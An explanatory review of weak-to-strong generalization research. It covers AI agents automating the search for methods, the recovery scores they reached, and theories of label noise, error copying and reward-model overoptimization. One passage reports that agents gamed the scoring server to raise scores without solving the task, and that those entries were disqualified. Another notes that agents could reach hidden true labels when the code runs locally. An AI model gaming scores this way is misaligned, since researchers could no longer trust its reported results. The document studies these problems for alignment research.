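*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a weak-to-strong experiment in which the student had no instruction tuning and AI agents did most of the research. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference task, and the best one recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 0.97 of the gap.

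The agents' recovery of 0.97 is far above the 0.10 that was typical for reward modeling in 2023. But the agents could use a server that scored each of their attempts against the true labels, which nobody supervising a superhuman model would have. We therefore can't assume that recovery would be as high on a task without an answer key.

### Three yes-or-no tasks

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models was substantial, the supervisor did better than guessing on all three tasks, and each training run took less than two hours.

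| Task | What the model judges | Training data and familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Math checking | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Code checking | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

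RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are public tests for reward models, AIME is an American mathematics competition, and TACO is a collection of programming problems. For chat preference, the reported recovery combines results on familiar and unfamiliar test data. In code checking, each difficulty level had equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, so a model couldn't do well just by marking solutions to hard problems as wrong.

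The chat preference task is close to the 2023 reward modeling task, but agents only had to submit predictions for the test pairs. They didn't have to produce a single model that scores replies, which developers need for RLHF. A method could score well by combining many models, even if running them all during reinforcement learning would take a lot of compute.

### Earlier methods and the order of the tasks

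The four methods that the researchers tuned by hand were:

- naive finetuning on the weak labels
- finetuning only on the labels the supervisor was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, in which the strong model supplies the labels, starting from its own untrained answers
- critic training, in which reinforcement learning teaches the strong model to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge

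Wen and colleagues also tried prompting the student without training it, using a prompt that Anthropic had carefully optimized for its own pretrained models. They report that most of these baselines scored around 0.2, and they don't single out any task as much harder than the others.

In 2023, recovery on preferences was well below typical recovery on classification, but that gap doesn't clearly reappear in the 2026 results. Anthropic describes the agents' later result on code checking, 0.47, as double the human baseline. If this means the baseline for code, the best earlier method recovered about 0.23 or 0.24 there, almost the same as on chat preference. The standard methods did about as badly on math and code checking, which have definite answers, as on chat preference, where people disagree.

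The test used only one pair of models and did not include chess or the 22 language datasets. Checking a hard program may also be more difficult for a 4-billion-parameter model than judging the tone of a tweet. The result still counts somewhat against the view that preferences are unusually resistant to weak supervision, because the same small student did poorly on all three tasks.

### Nine agents and a scoreboard

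Each agent had an isolated workspace, the baseline code and tools for training models. The researchers removed the labels for the training and test data from the workspaces. Agents chose what to try, ran the experiments and sent their predictions to the scoring server, which returned the recovery. They could also post findings to a shared forum and copy one another's code. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

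People still shaped the search in one way that mattered. Each agent received a short, vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight. In a second run without these suggestions, the nine agents soon crowded into a few approaches, mostly self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. They reached almost three times the human baseline, which implies a recovery somewhat below 0.69. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, treats the choice of directions as the one meaningful part that humans still played. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

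Agents performed worse with more detailed guidance. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps from proposal to full experiment, agents rushed into compute-heavy training runs. Without that sequence, they tended to test an idea using little compute first. These comparisons come from development runs, so they are less reliable than the main result.

The paper describes five of the agents' methods in detail:

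| Method | Main idea | Recovery on chat preference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with evolution strategy | Find a direction in the student's hidden states that separates better from worse replies, then train for consistent answers | 0.93 |
| Estimated noise | Estimate where the supervisor errs and correct its labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keep the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representation | 0.75 |
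| Two-phase curriculum | Train on the supervisor's most confident labels, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Learnability | Weaken the labels that the student finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

None of the five has the record score of 0.97. The curriculum result is the most puzzling, because the method differs so little from one the humans had already tuned. The student trains for two epochs on the most confident half of the labels, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. Training on confident labels alone had recovered no more than 0.23. Perhaps the second phase matters a great deal, or perhaps the agents found much better training settings than two people could in a week. Some of the difference may also come from picking the best of many scores.

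### A probe and an evolution strategy

The method that reached 0.93 gets most of its information from the strong model and uses the weak labels mainly to point it in the right direction:

1. Show the strong model each training pair in both orders and record its hidden states. At each layer, train a probe, a small classifier that reads those states, without using any labels. The probe looks for a direction along which the answer reverses when the replies swap places. Keep the layer where the probe has the lowest loss.
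2. The probe can separate two groups of replies but can't tell which group is better. Choose the reading that agrees with the weak labels on most pairs.
3. Weight each pair. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so the weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small constant.
4. Draw a training set in which pairs with high weights appear more often, and finetune the strong model on it for one pass, with each pair in both orders.
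5. Improve the model further with an evolution strategy, described below.
6. Repeat all this with 16 random seeds. At test time, ask each model about the pair in both orders, then average the 16 answers after dropping the most extreme ones.

Ordinary training calculates how a change in each of the model's weights would affect the loss. An evolution strategy instead makes a small random change to the weights, tests both that change and its opposite, and moves toward whichever does better. In this case the test used 200 unlabeled training pairs, and the score was the average of

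(1 − |p − (1 − p_swap)|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the probability the model gives to reply A being better when A comes first, and p_swap is the probability it gives to B being better when B comes first. The first factor is high when the two answers are consistent, and the second when the model is confident. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 in the first order and B a probability of 0.1 in the second scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A model that simply prefers whichever reply comes first, with a probability of 0.9 each time, scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

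This score doesn't depend on which reply is actually better, so a model that confidently picked the worse reply every time, in both orders, would do just as well. The weak labels prevent this because they were used earlier to orient the probe and to train the model for one pass. The method is therefore a fairly pure example of what Burns and colleagues hoped for in 2023, when they suggested that weak labels only need to indicate which of a model's existing abilities to use.

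The recovery figure of 0.93 may somewhat overstate the method's success. Averaging 16 models and showing them each pair in both orders would probably also help models trained on true labels. If the ceiling was a single model trained in the ordinary way, some of the 0.93 comes from the averaging rather than from better use of the weak labels.

### Estimating the supervisor's errors

The method that reached 0.78 corrects the weak labels before the student trains on them. It weighs each label against the strong model's own prediction and gives the label less influence on the kinds of pairs where the supervisor seems unreliable.

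1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders. Three wordings and two orders give six answers. Their average is the model's opinion, and their spread shows how stable it is.
2. Estimate two rates for each kind of pair: t, the probability that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and f, the probability that it picks A when B is better. Both can vary with the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's opinion, the stability of that opinion and whether the two models agree.
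3. Combine the weak label with the strong model's opinion to get a corrected label.
4. Finetune the student on the corrected labels. Then estimate the rates again with the student's predictions as an additional guide, correct the labels again and retrain. The method runs two such rounds.

Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation–maximization, or EM. Step 2 looks impossible without true labels, but the strong model's opinions can stand in for them. Suppose the strong model is 90% sure of A on one group of pairs and 90% sure of B on another, and suppose these confidences are accurate. If the supervisor picks A on 66% of the first group and 34% of the second, then

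0.9t + 0.1f = 0.66 and 0.1t + 0.9f = 0.34

which gives t = 0.7 and f = 0.3. The agents' method fits many such relationships at once by choosing the rates that make the observed weak labels most likely.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If the strong model gives A a probability of π and the supervisor picks A, the corrected label is

P(A is better) = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

With t = 0.7 and f = 0.3, if the strong model rates both responses equally likely to be better (π = 0.5), the label stays at 0.70, the supervisor's reliability. If the strong model strongly favors B (π = 0.1), the corrected label falls to about 0.21, so the student is trained to treat B as probably better. At π = 0.45, the label is 0.66, so the correction barely changes it.

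The method therefore needs a strong model whose predictions are confident and mostly correct before training. If those predictions are confident but wrong, the method will replace good labels with bad ones.

### Transfer to math and code

The agents had searched for methods on the chat preference task alone. The researchers then applied two of the resulting methods to math and code checking. They allowed themselves to adjust settings such as the learning rate but not to add or remove parts.

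The best method recovered 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic. The other method recovered 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relies heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker on code than on math. The estimated-noise method also relies heavily on those answers, but Wen and colleagues don't say whether it was the method that failed on code.

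The math result is the best evidence that the agents found something more general than tricks for one test set. A method tuned only to quirks of HelpSteer and RewardBench pairs would be unlikely to recover nearly the whole gap on competition mathematics. The code result suggests a limit that has little to do with preferences. The student has less ability for the weak labels to bring out when it has no good idea of the answer.

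The best method had the highest recovery on chat preference, the task closest to alignment, followed by math and then code. But the agents had optimized the method for chat preference, which gives that task an unfair advantage. The difference between math and code is more informative because the agents had not optimized the method for either.

### A trial on production data

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of helpfulness preferences and Anthropic's infrastructure for training commercial models. The best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

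Anthropic describes this trial as a test of the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that description. According to the paper, the trial tested the estimated-noise method, which had scored 0.78. It is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

Wen and colleagues attribute this result to the strong model, Sonnet 4, whose preferences on the production pairs were too slight to correct many labels. When preferences are this slight, π stays near 0.5 and the corrected label hardly differs from the weak one. They had asked the model to choose between A and B with a single token. They suspect that they failed to draw out what it knew, and that it might have shown stronger preferences if it had reasoned before choosing, but they didn't try this.

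That explanation is plausible, but it is also plausible that production comparisons are closer calls than the pairs in public datasets, in which case reasoning would help less. The researchers also acknowledge that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. A method found on a 4-billion-parameter student may not suit a much larger one, and vice versa. Approaches that relied on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed in the agents' search, but the researchers think they might work with more capable models.

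### What unlimited scoring does to the 0.97

Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The winning method's score on such data is biased upward, because the method wins partly by luck.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a method's true recovery is 0.90 and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 100 runs will score about 0.975 on average. Luck could therefore account for the last few hundredths, but raising 0.23 to 0.97 by luck would require noise about ten times as large.

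A search guided by scores can gradually shape a method to fit the test data, as well as pick lucky runs. Including RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 doesn't prevent this, because the scores that guided the agents were partly based on those datasets, even though the students never trained on them. Agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the task, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries.

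The scoring matters even if every submission was honest. The student models trained on weak labels, but the agents spent hundreds of hours using feedback from true labels to choose how to train them. Burns and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale in 2023. People supervising a superhuman model would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it also worked on tasks without them.

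The transfer results are closer to that situation than the 0.97 is. They range from a recovery of 0.94 on math to a method that made results worse on code. They may still slightly overstate recovery, because the researchers could adjust settings on the new tasks. The cleanest test would be to finalize a method, then run it once on a preference dataset that wasn't used in the search.

The researchers report their results as recovery rather than accuracy, so it isn't clear how many more pairs the best student got right. If the ceiling was 20 points above the supervisor, raising recovery from 0.23 to 0.97 means about 15 more correct answers per 100 pairs. If it was 8 points above, the same increase means about 6 more.

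### Responses and follow-up work

*takes on automating alignment*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the comparison with humans, suggesting that people who had run as many experiments could have beaten the agents. The comparison was uneven because two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods, while nine agents started from that finished work and could invent new ones. The criticism doesn't undermine the practical result, since agents can run that many experiments cheaply, but it does mean that 0.23 is a poor estimate of the best that human researchers could achieve.

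A second objection is that the task suited agents unusually well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) class it among tasks with an automatic score and describe the human comparison as "bounded". They gave agents running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars for each. The agents managed the engineering, but the original researchers graded both resulting papers as clear rejections. Anthropic had already acknowledged in April that it deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, and that the result did not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

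In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about the measure itself. They note that humans devised recovery and agents then optimized it. Any flaw in a measure affects all the research that optimizes it, and they expect flaws to be harder to spot once agents devise the measures as well. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help train agents for research that nobody can score automatically. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone could confirm that it had helped, because that would require judging work that people can't judge reliably.

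Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good evaluations will become the main bottleneck. Agents still needed help with this in October 2026, when Li, Jin and colleagues had them build benchmarks for other research agents (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026). An agent working alone produced a benchmark that was too easy to be of much use, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98.0 out of 100. With a detailed human specification and selected source material, the score on one benchmark fell to 65.9. The humans had supplied the kind of judgment about what to measure that went into the weak-to-strong testbed before the agents started.

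Later Anthropic-affiliated work also made scoring stricter. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) kept one benchmark entirely hidden from their agents and warned that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upward.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the 0.97 result as of early December 2026, although the code and data are public. Anyone attempting one would have to be careful about where the agents run, because the simplest way of running the code locally may let an agent reach the true labels, according to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the code's documentation. A cheaper and more useful first step would be to skip the agents and test the finished methods with new models on preference data that the original search did not use.

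## Why recovery differs between tasks

Preferences were the hardest of the three tasks in 2023, but recovery can also be low on tasks with definite answers. Training on a GPT-2 supervisor's labels recovered only 4% of the gap on BoolQ, a dataset of factual questions about a passage. In the 2026 experiment with AI agents, the standard methods recovered about 20% of the gap on math and code checking as well as on chat preference. A good explanation should therefore cover more than preferences. The main candidates are noise in human labels, supervisor errors that are easy to copy, and strong models that don't clearly represent the task.

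### Noisy human labels

People often disagree about which of two replies is better, so some of the preferences in a test set are effectively wrong. Suppose that each test label is wrong with probability η, whatever the pair and whatever the models predict. A model with true accuracy a scores a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a

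The supervisor, student and ceiling accuracies all change by this same formula. The added η cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from another, and the factor 1 − 2η cancels in the ratio:

measured recovery = (1 − 2η)(student − weak) / ((1 − 2η)(ceiling − weak)) = true recovery

If a supervisor has a true accuracy of 70%, its student 75% and the ceiling 90%, recovery is 25%. If a random quarter of the test labels are wrong, the measured accuracies fall to 60%, 62.5% and 70%, but recovery is still 25%. The accuracies in the 2023 reward modeling chart are similar, between 60% and 72%. Random test noise could therefore explain why the gap between supervisor and ceiling was so narrow, but not why students closed only a tenth of it.

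Label noise makes each recovery figure less reliable. The student's score differs from the supervisor's only on pairs where they choose different replies, and wrong labels don't change the number of such pairs. The standard error of the student's gain therefore stays about the same while the gap shrinks, and the error in recovery grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the share of labels that are wrong. That factor is 1.25 when η is 10%, 2 at 25% and 5 at 40%. But larger random errors would push some results up and others down, so they are unlikely to explain why recovery on reward modeling was almost always between zero and 20%.

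In practice, labels are noisier on close calls than on clear-cut pairs. Each pair's contribution to the measured gain is weighted by 1 − 2η, where η is the probability that its label is wrong, so a pair on which people are evenly split adds nothing. Recovery would look too low if the student's improvements were mostly on close calls and the ceiling model's were mostly on clear-cut pairs, and too high in the reverse case.

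Noise in the human preferences used to train the supervisor could matter more, because it makes the supervisor less accurate. A small model that sees each comparison once can't memorize which labels were wrong, so the noise is likely to show up as consistent misjudgments, which a student can learn. But noise also lowers the ceiling, so its net effect on recovery is hard to predict. A simple test would be to corrupt the human labels in a classification dataset before training the supervisor and the ceiling model, then see whether recovery falls toward 10%. In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels. Students then matched the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but their final accuracy did not improve.

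Systematic labeler bias is a more promising explanation. Suppose a company's labelers favor long replies more than most people do. The ceiling learns this preference from thousands of their choices. Pretraining doesn't teach it to the student, so the student learns only as much of it as the small supervisor picked up. In an invented example, the supervisor scores 62% and the ceiling 70%, with 5 of the 8 points between them coming from the labelers' preferences and 3 from better judgment of quality. A student that gains half of the quality points and none of the others recovers 1.5 of the 8 points, or 19%, even though it did fairly well on the part most users care about.

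If this is right, recovery should rise when researchers test all three models on preferences from different labelers, because knowing the original labelers' habits would no longer help the ceiling model. Le and colleagues found higher average recovery on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. This is weak support, since the gaps were small and the datasets also differed in prompts and replies.

### Errors that are easy to copy

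Two equally accurate sets of labels can have very different effects on a student. Random errors tend to average out over many examples, but a student can learn errors that follow a pattern.

Burns and colleagues first tested how the type of supervisor error affects recovery on science questions, using linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They let each supervisor use only some of the numbers in each activation and let the student use more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. These students barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the true labels until the labels were as accurate as the supervisors. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

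In a third version, they added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the noise.

The researchers went on to finetune whole models on language datasets. For each dataset they made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different errors:

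- the weak supervisor's own errors
- errors on random examples
- errors on the longest examples
- errors on the shortest examples
- errors where the strong ceiling was least confident
- errors where the strong ceiling was most confidently correct

Recovery varied widely with the type of error in the labels. When the errors were on the longest examples, students learned them much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training, without the usual late decline.

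The most extreme test made the weak label trivial to copy by stating it in every prompt, with wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average recovery fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Results with the confidence loss were very uneven, and it still achieved some recovery on several tasks.

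These tests show that changing only the pattern of errors can raise recovery from near zero to a high level. But they included no preference data, so they don't show that easily copied errors caused the low recovery in reward modeling.

On all three tasks, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did. In classification, the trend was especially strong on examples that the supervisor got wrong. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data.

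Copying the supervisor less doesn't always raise recovery. In chess, larger students agreed with the supervisor less, but their recovery was also lower. A student that rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the right one, but a student that rejects a wrong chess move can easily choose another wrong move.

Comparing tasks instead of model sizes seems to favor the copying explanation. Reward modeling students shared most of their supervisors' apparent mistakes, while some classification students shared fewer than half. But noisy test labels could explain much of this difference.

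To see how, return to the supervisor at 70% and the student at 75%. Suppose the student agrees with the supervisor on 90% of the pairs the supervisor really gets right and 60% of those it really gets wrong. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, the supervisor appears to be mistaken on 40 of every 100 pairs:

| Apparent supervisor mistakes | Number of pairs | Student agrees on |
|---|---|---|
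| Supervisor right, label wrong | 17.5 | 15.75 |
| Supervisor wrong, label right | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Total | 40 | 29.25 |

Random noise in the test labels makes the student seem to copy 73% of the supervisor's mistakes, although the true figure is 60%. The noise leaves recovery unchanged. Researchers could correct the inflated figure with a test set in which several people judged each pair.

### Whether the strong model represents the task

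Weak labels can bring out an ability only if the strong model already has it in some form. Researchers often check for this by training a linear probe on the model's frozen activations with true labels. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on some of their language datasets, compared with 82% for full finetuning on true labels, so the activations did not represent most of the tasks fully linearly. But when they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on true labels, accuracy rose to 78%. This closed 60% of the gap between the other two methods and clearly beat the naive student.

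The student's activations therefore contained better information than its answers showed. Finetuning on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from its activations, even though it also taught the student to repeat some of its supervisor's mistakes. Le and colleagues worried that finetuning could instead damage useful features.

The researchers reported no such probes for reward modeling, so the evidence there is indirect. Generative finetuning raised recovery by 10 to 20 points, which is consistent with pretrained models representing the quality of replies poorly at first. In the trial on Anthropic's production data, Claude Sonnet 4's preferences were too slight to correct many weak labels. Both results have other possible explanations, such as leaked information for the first and a poorly chosen prompt for the second.

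Yao and colleagues have the most direct data on preferences. For the first 50 saved versions of each of their two strong models, they compared the accuracy of a linear probe with the accuracy of a weakly supervised student. They also tested whether the model's evaluation loss, which measures how well it predicts text, tracked the student's accuracy equally well. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that each measure accounts for:

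| Strong model and data | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases. However, these students were also linear layers on a frozen model, and differed from the probes mainly in being trained on weak labels instead of true ones. This setup almost guarantees a strong correlation between the two. The results would mean more if probe accuracy also predicted how well fully finetuned students perform, or explained why recovery is higher on one task than another.

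A good representation doesn't guarantee high recovery. In an image classification experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older network, to supervise simple classifiers built on two newer networks that had learned from images without any labels:

| Strong network | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |

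Recovery was substantial even though neither strong network was pretrained on labeled examples. The network with the better representation produced the more accurate student but had lower recovery, because its ceiling was much higher.

The 2026 results on chat preference suggest that pretrained models already have a concept of better replies. The agents' probe method, which took most of its information from the student's own hidden states, recovered far more of the gap than any standard method. Even if the agents' use of test scores inflated that result, the pretrained model evidently contained most of the relevant information, and the standard methods failed to bring it out.

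Code checking may be different, because Wen and colleagues attribute one method's failure there to the student's weak untrained answers.

### What theory says about the student's gain

Several theoretical papers connect error copying with representation. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that a student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree, called the misfit.

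Let w, s and t be the functions that give the supervisor's prediction, the student's prediction and the true value for each example. Let D(f, g) be the average squared difference between two functions. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Squared difference is the measure of error.
- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds if training changes only the model's last linear layer.
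- The true function t is in that set.
- The student finds the function in the set that best fits the weak labels over the whole data distribution, as if it had unlimited data.

Under these assumptions,

D(s, t) ≤ D(w, t) − D(s, w)

The left side is the student's error. On the right are the supervisor's error and the misfit.

The proof is short. Since s and t are both in the convex set, so is every point on the line between them. The student s is the closest point in the set to w, so taking a small step from s toward t can't bring it closer to w. This means that the average of (w − s)(t − s) can't be positive. Expanding the supervisor's error gives

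D(w, t) = D(w, s) + D(s, t) − 2 × average of (w − s)(t − s)

and dropping the last term, which is never negative once its minus sign is included, gives the inequality. It is a version of Pythagoras's theorem for a triangle whose angle at s is at least 90 degrees.

The ceiling has zero error in this setting because the student could represent the truth exactly. Recovery measured in squared error is therefore at least D(s, w) / D(w, t), the misfit between student and supervisor divided by the supervisor's error. If recovery is only 10%, the misfit is at most a tenth of the supervisor's error. For preference tasks, the theorem thus predicts that a student with poor recovery closely follows its supervisor, which fits the high agreement between the two in the 2023 reward modeling results.

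Researchers can estimate the misfit without true labels, so it could be a useful warning sign. But a student that represents the task badly may also disagree with its supervisor, so a large misfit does not prove success. The theorem excludes that case because it applies only to students that can represent the truth.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the strong model can only approximate the truth and learns from a limited number of examples. Its bound adds several error terms, one of them proportional to √ε, where ε is the smallest error the strong model could achieve. If ε is 0.0025, √ε is 0.05, so this term could easily exceed a misfit of 0.01. The bound may therefore not guarantee any improvement over the weak model on preferences, since no one expects a model to represent labelers' choices exactly.

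*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other losses but notes that a lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose people prefer reply A 70% of the time, the supervisor predicts 55% and the student predicts 65%. The student is closer to the true rate, but both models pick A, so their pairwise accuracy is the same.

The same paper points out that if the student can represent the supervisor's function, its best fit is an exact copy, with no misfit and no gain. In this theory, a student improves on its supervisor because it can express the truth but not all of the supervisor's errors. A large model with all its weights trained can probably express both. Its advantage would then depend on stopping training before it fits the errors, as in the simulations by Oh and colleagues, where students improved early and got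 worse later.

Yao and colleagues add pretraining to the explanation. In their simplified model, a student with no pretraining fails to learn a difficult concept even from true labels. If pretraining has brought the student close enough to the concept, it keeps improving until it reaches a limit set by the supervisor's bias. Low recovery on preferences could therefore come from a poor starting point or a biased supervisor, and the theory can't be used to tell which applied in 2023.

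### Inherited errors and the choice of supervisor

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of the misfit result for students that train a linear layer by squared loss. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part it can't represent, which it filters out. The student's gain equals the filtered error minus the error it would have made with true labels. Since that last quantity is the ceiling's error, recovery in terms of squared error becomes

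recovery = 1 − inherited error / (supervisor error − ceiling error)

In one example, two supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one and 6 with the other. This can happen if the ceiling's error is 2 and the supervisor's error has one part of size 4 and another of size 1. A student that filters out the larger part and inherits the smaller one has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, so recovery is 67%. A student that filters out the smaller part and inherits the larger one has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, so recovery is −33%.

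Recovery on preference tasks may depend on what kind of mistakes small reward models make. A bias toward long replies would be especially harmful, because any large language model can represent length and would learn the bias in full. Mistakes that come from the small model's confusion about a subject may be hard for the larger model to represent simply, in which case it would tend not to learn them. If small reward models depend more on features such as length and tone than small classifiers do, recovery would be lower on preference tasks than on classification, even with equally accurate labels.

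Li and Cai also show that unlabeled data can't generally reveal which supervisor is best for a given student. They construct two situations where every prediction is the same but the best way to combine two supervisors differs. A limited number of true labels can settle the choice. Their experiments use only synthetic data, and they leave open how often the most accurate supervisor is a poor choice in practice.

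### Separate abilities

Success on one task may also have little effect on another. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained students of up to 7 billion parameters on weak labels for eight datasets at once, including mathematics, planning, science and commonsense reasoning. These students did about as well as students trained on one dataset each.

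Replacing the labels for some abilities with labels from a smaller supervisor hardly changed performance on the other abilities. Performance on those also held up when some abilities were removed from the training data. Good labels for science questions therefore wouldn't make up for bad labels on mathematics.

None of the eight datasets contained preferences, but if the pattern holds for preference data, high recovery on classification is poor evidence about recovery on reward modeling. The pattern could also apply within a preference dataset. People may choose a reply for its accuracy, tone, length or safety, and a student model may recover some of these judgments better than others. The 10% recovery on the ChatGPT comparisons could then be an average of good recovery on some judgments and almost none on others.

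### Which explanations fit, and how to separate them

Different explanations fit different cases:

| Case | Explanation that fits best | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with the weak label in the prompt | Errors that are easy to copy | None, since the researchers created the effect deliberately |
| Chess with a much weaker supervisor | Weak labels that contain too little information about good moves | Later students needed to learn the answer format, so their results are hard to compare |
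| Reward modeling in 2023 | Copied errors, labeler bias or a poor representation | No experiment varied these separately |
| Standard methods on chat preference in 2026 | Training that fails to bring out what the model represents | The agents tuned their better methods with test scores |
| Code checking in 2026 | A student with little grasp of the answers | Only one pair of models |
| The trial on production data | Preferences too slight to correct the labels | Researchers tried only one way of asking the model |

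For reward modeling in 2023, the evidence rules out only one explanation, uniform random noise in the test labels. Copied errors seem the most likely main cause, because the students followed their supervisors closely and the agents later got far better performance from a pretrained model on similar data. Labeler bias may well have contributed, and the private ChatGPT comparisons may contain more of it than public datasets.

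An experiment to separate the explanations would need one supervisor, one pretrained student and a preference dataset in which several people from two different groups had judged each pair. The researchers would train the supervisor and ceiling on one group's choices, measure naive recovery, and then make four changes, one at a time:

1. Replace the weak labels with the first group's labels, corrupted at random to the same accuracy. A large rise in recovery would show that the pattern of the supervisor's errors matters. Random corruption should help on any task, so the rise has to be larger than the one from the same change on a classification dataset.
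2. Test all three models on the second group's choices. Recovery should rise if much of the ceiling's lead came from learning the first group's habits.
3. Finetune the student on the text of replies from weaker models only, before it sees any weak labels. A rise would point to a poor initial representation, without the possible leak in the 2023 version.
4. Use a classification dataset instead, with enough random errors added to its human labels to match the disagreement among the people judging replies. If recovery there falls to the level on preferences, noise in the training labels is a sufficient explanation.

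The researchers should also train the strong model on increasing numbers of true labels. If a few hundred bring it close to ceiling performance, it already represented most of what it needed, and the poor recovery comes from the weak labels or the training method. If it needs many thousands, it is probably learning something from the true labels that a student can't get from pretraining.

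## How far alignment still depends on reward models

Low recovery on reward modeling matters most if future alignment depends on reward models trained by people who can't reliably judge a model's work, which was a reasonable expectation in 2023. Burns and colleagues planned to take a pretrained model that knows more than people do and use weak supervision to bring out one safety-relevant judgment, such as whether a statement is true, an action endangers lives or a program contains a backdoor. If that judgment proved robust enough, developers could turn it into a reward model and train an assistant against it. If not, people could still consult the model as an "oracle", one question at a time.

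Errors do more damage in a reward model than in an oracle. Suppose a safety model wrongly approves 1% of dangerous programs. Someone who consults it about ordinary programs will rarely run into these mistakes. But an assistant rewarded for each approval may learn to write the kind of program that the safety model wrongly approves, which would make the mistakes common.

The 2023 reward modeling task, however, used labelers' comparisons of chat replies that they could read and mostly understand, so it did not test judgments of this sort. A model could be poor at predicting labelers' preferences and good at finding backdoors, or the reverse. Whether a program contains a backdoor has a definite answer, which makes the question more like the 2023 classification tasks, where recovery was often higher. That is only mildly reassuring, because people could label those tasks fairly easily. The 10%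 figure comes from the kind of data companies used for RLHF, so it is weaker evidence about the judgments the plan required.

The plan also assumed that the elicited judgment would stay reliable when developers optimized against it, or that they would need to optimize only a little. Pairwise accuracy doesn't test either assumption.

### Overoptimization

Training against a reward model usually improves an assistant at first. If the training goes too far, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which is called overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,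 on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and could check the gold score at every stage.

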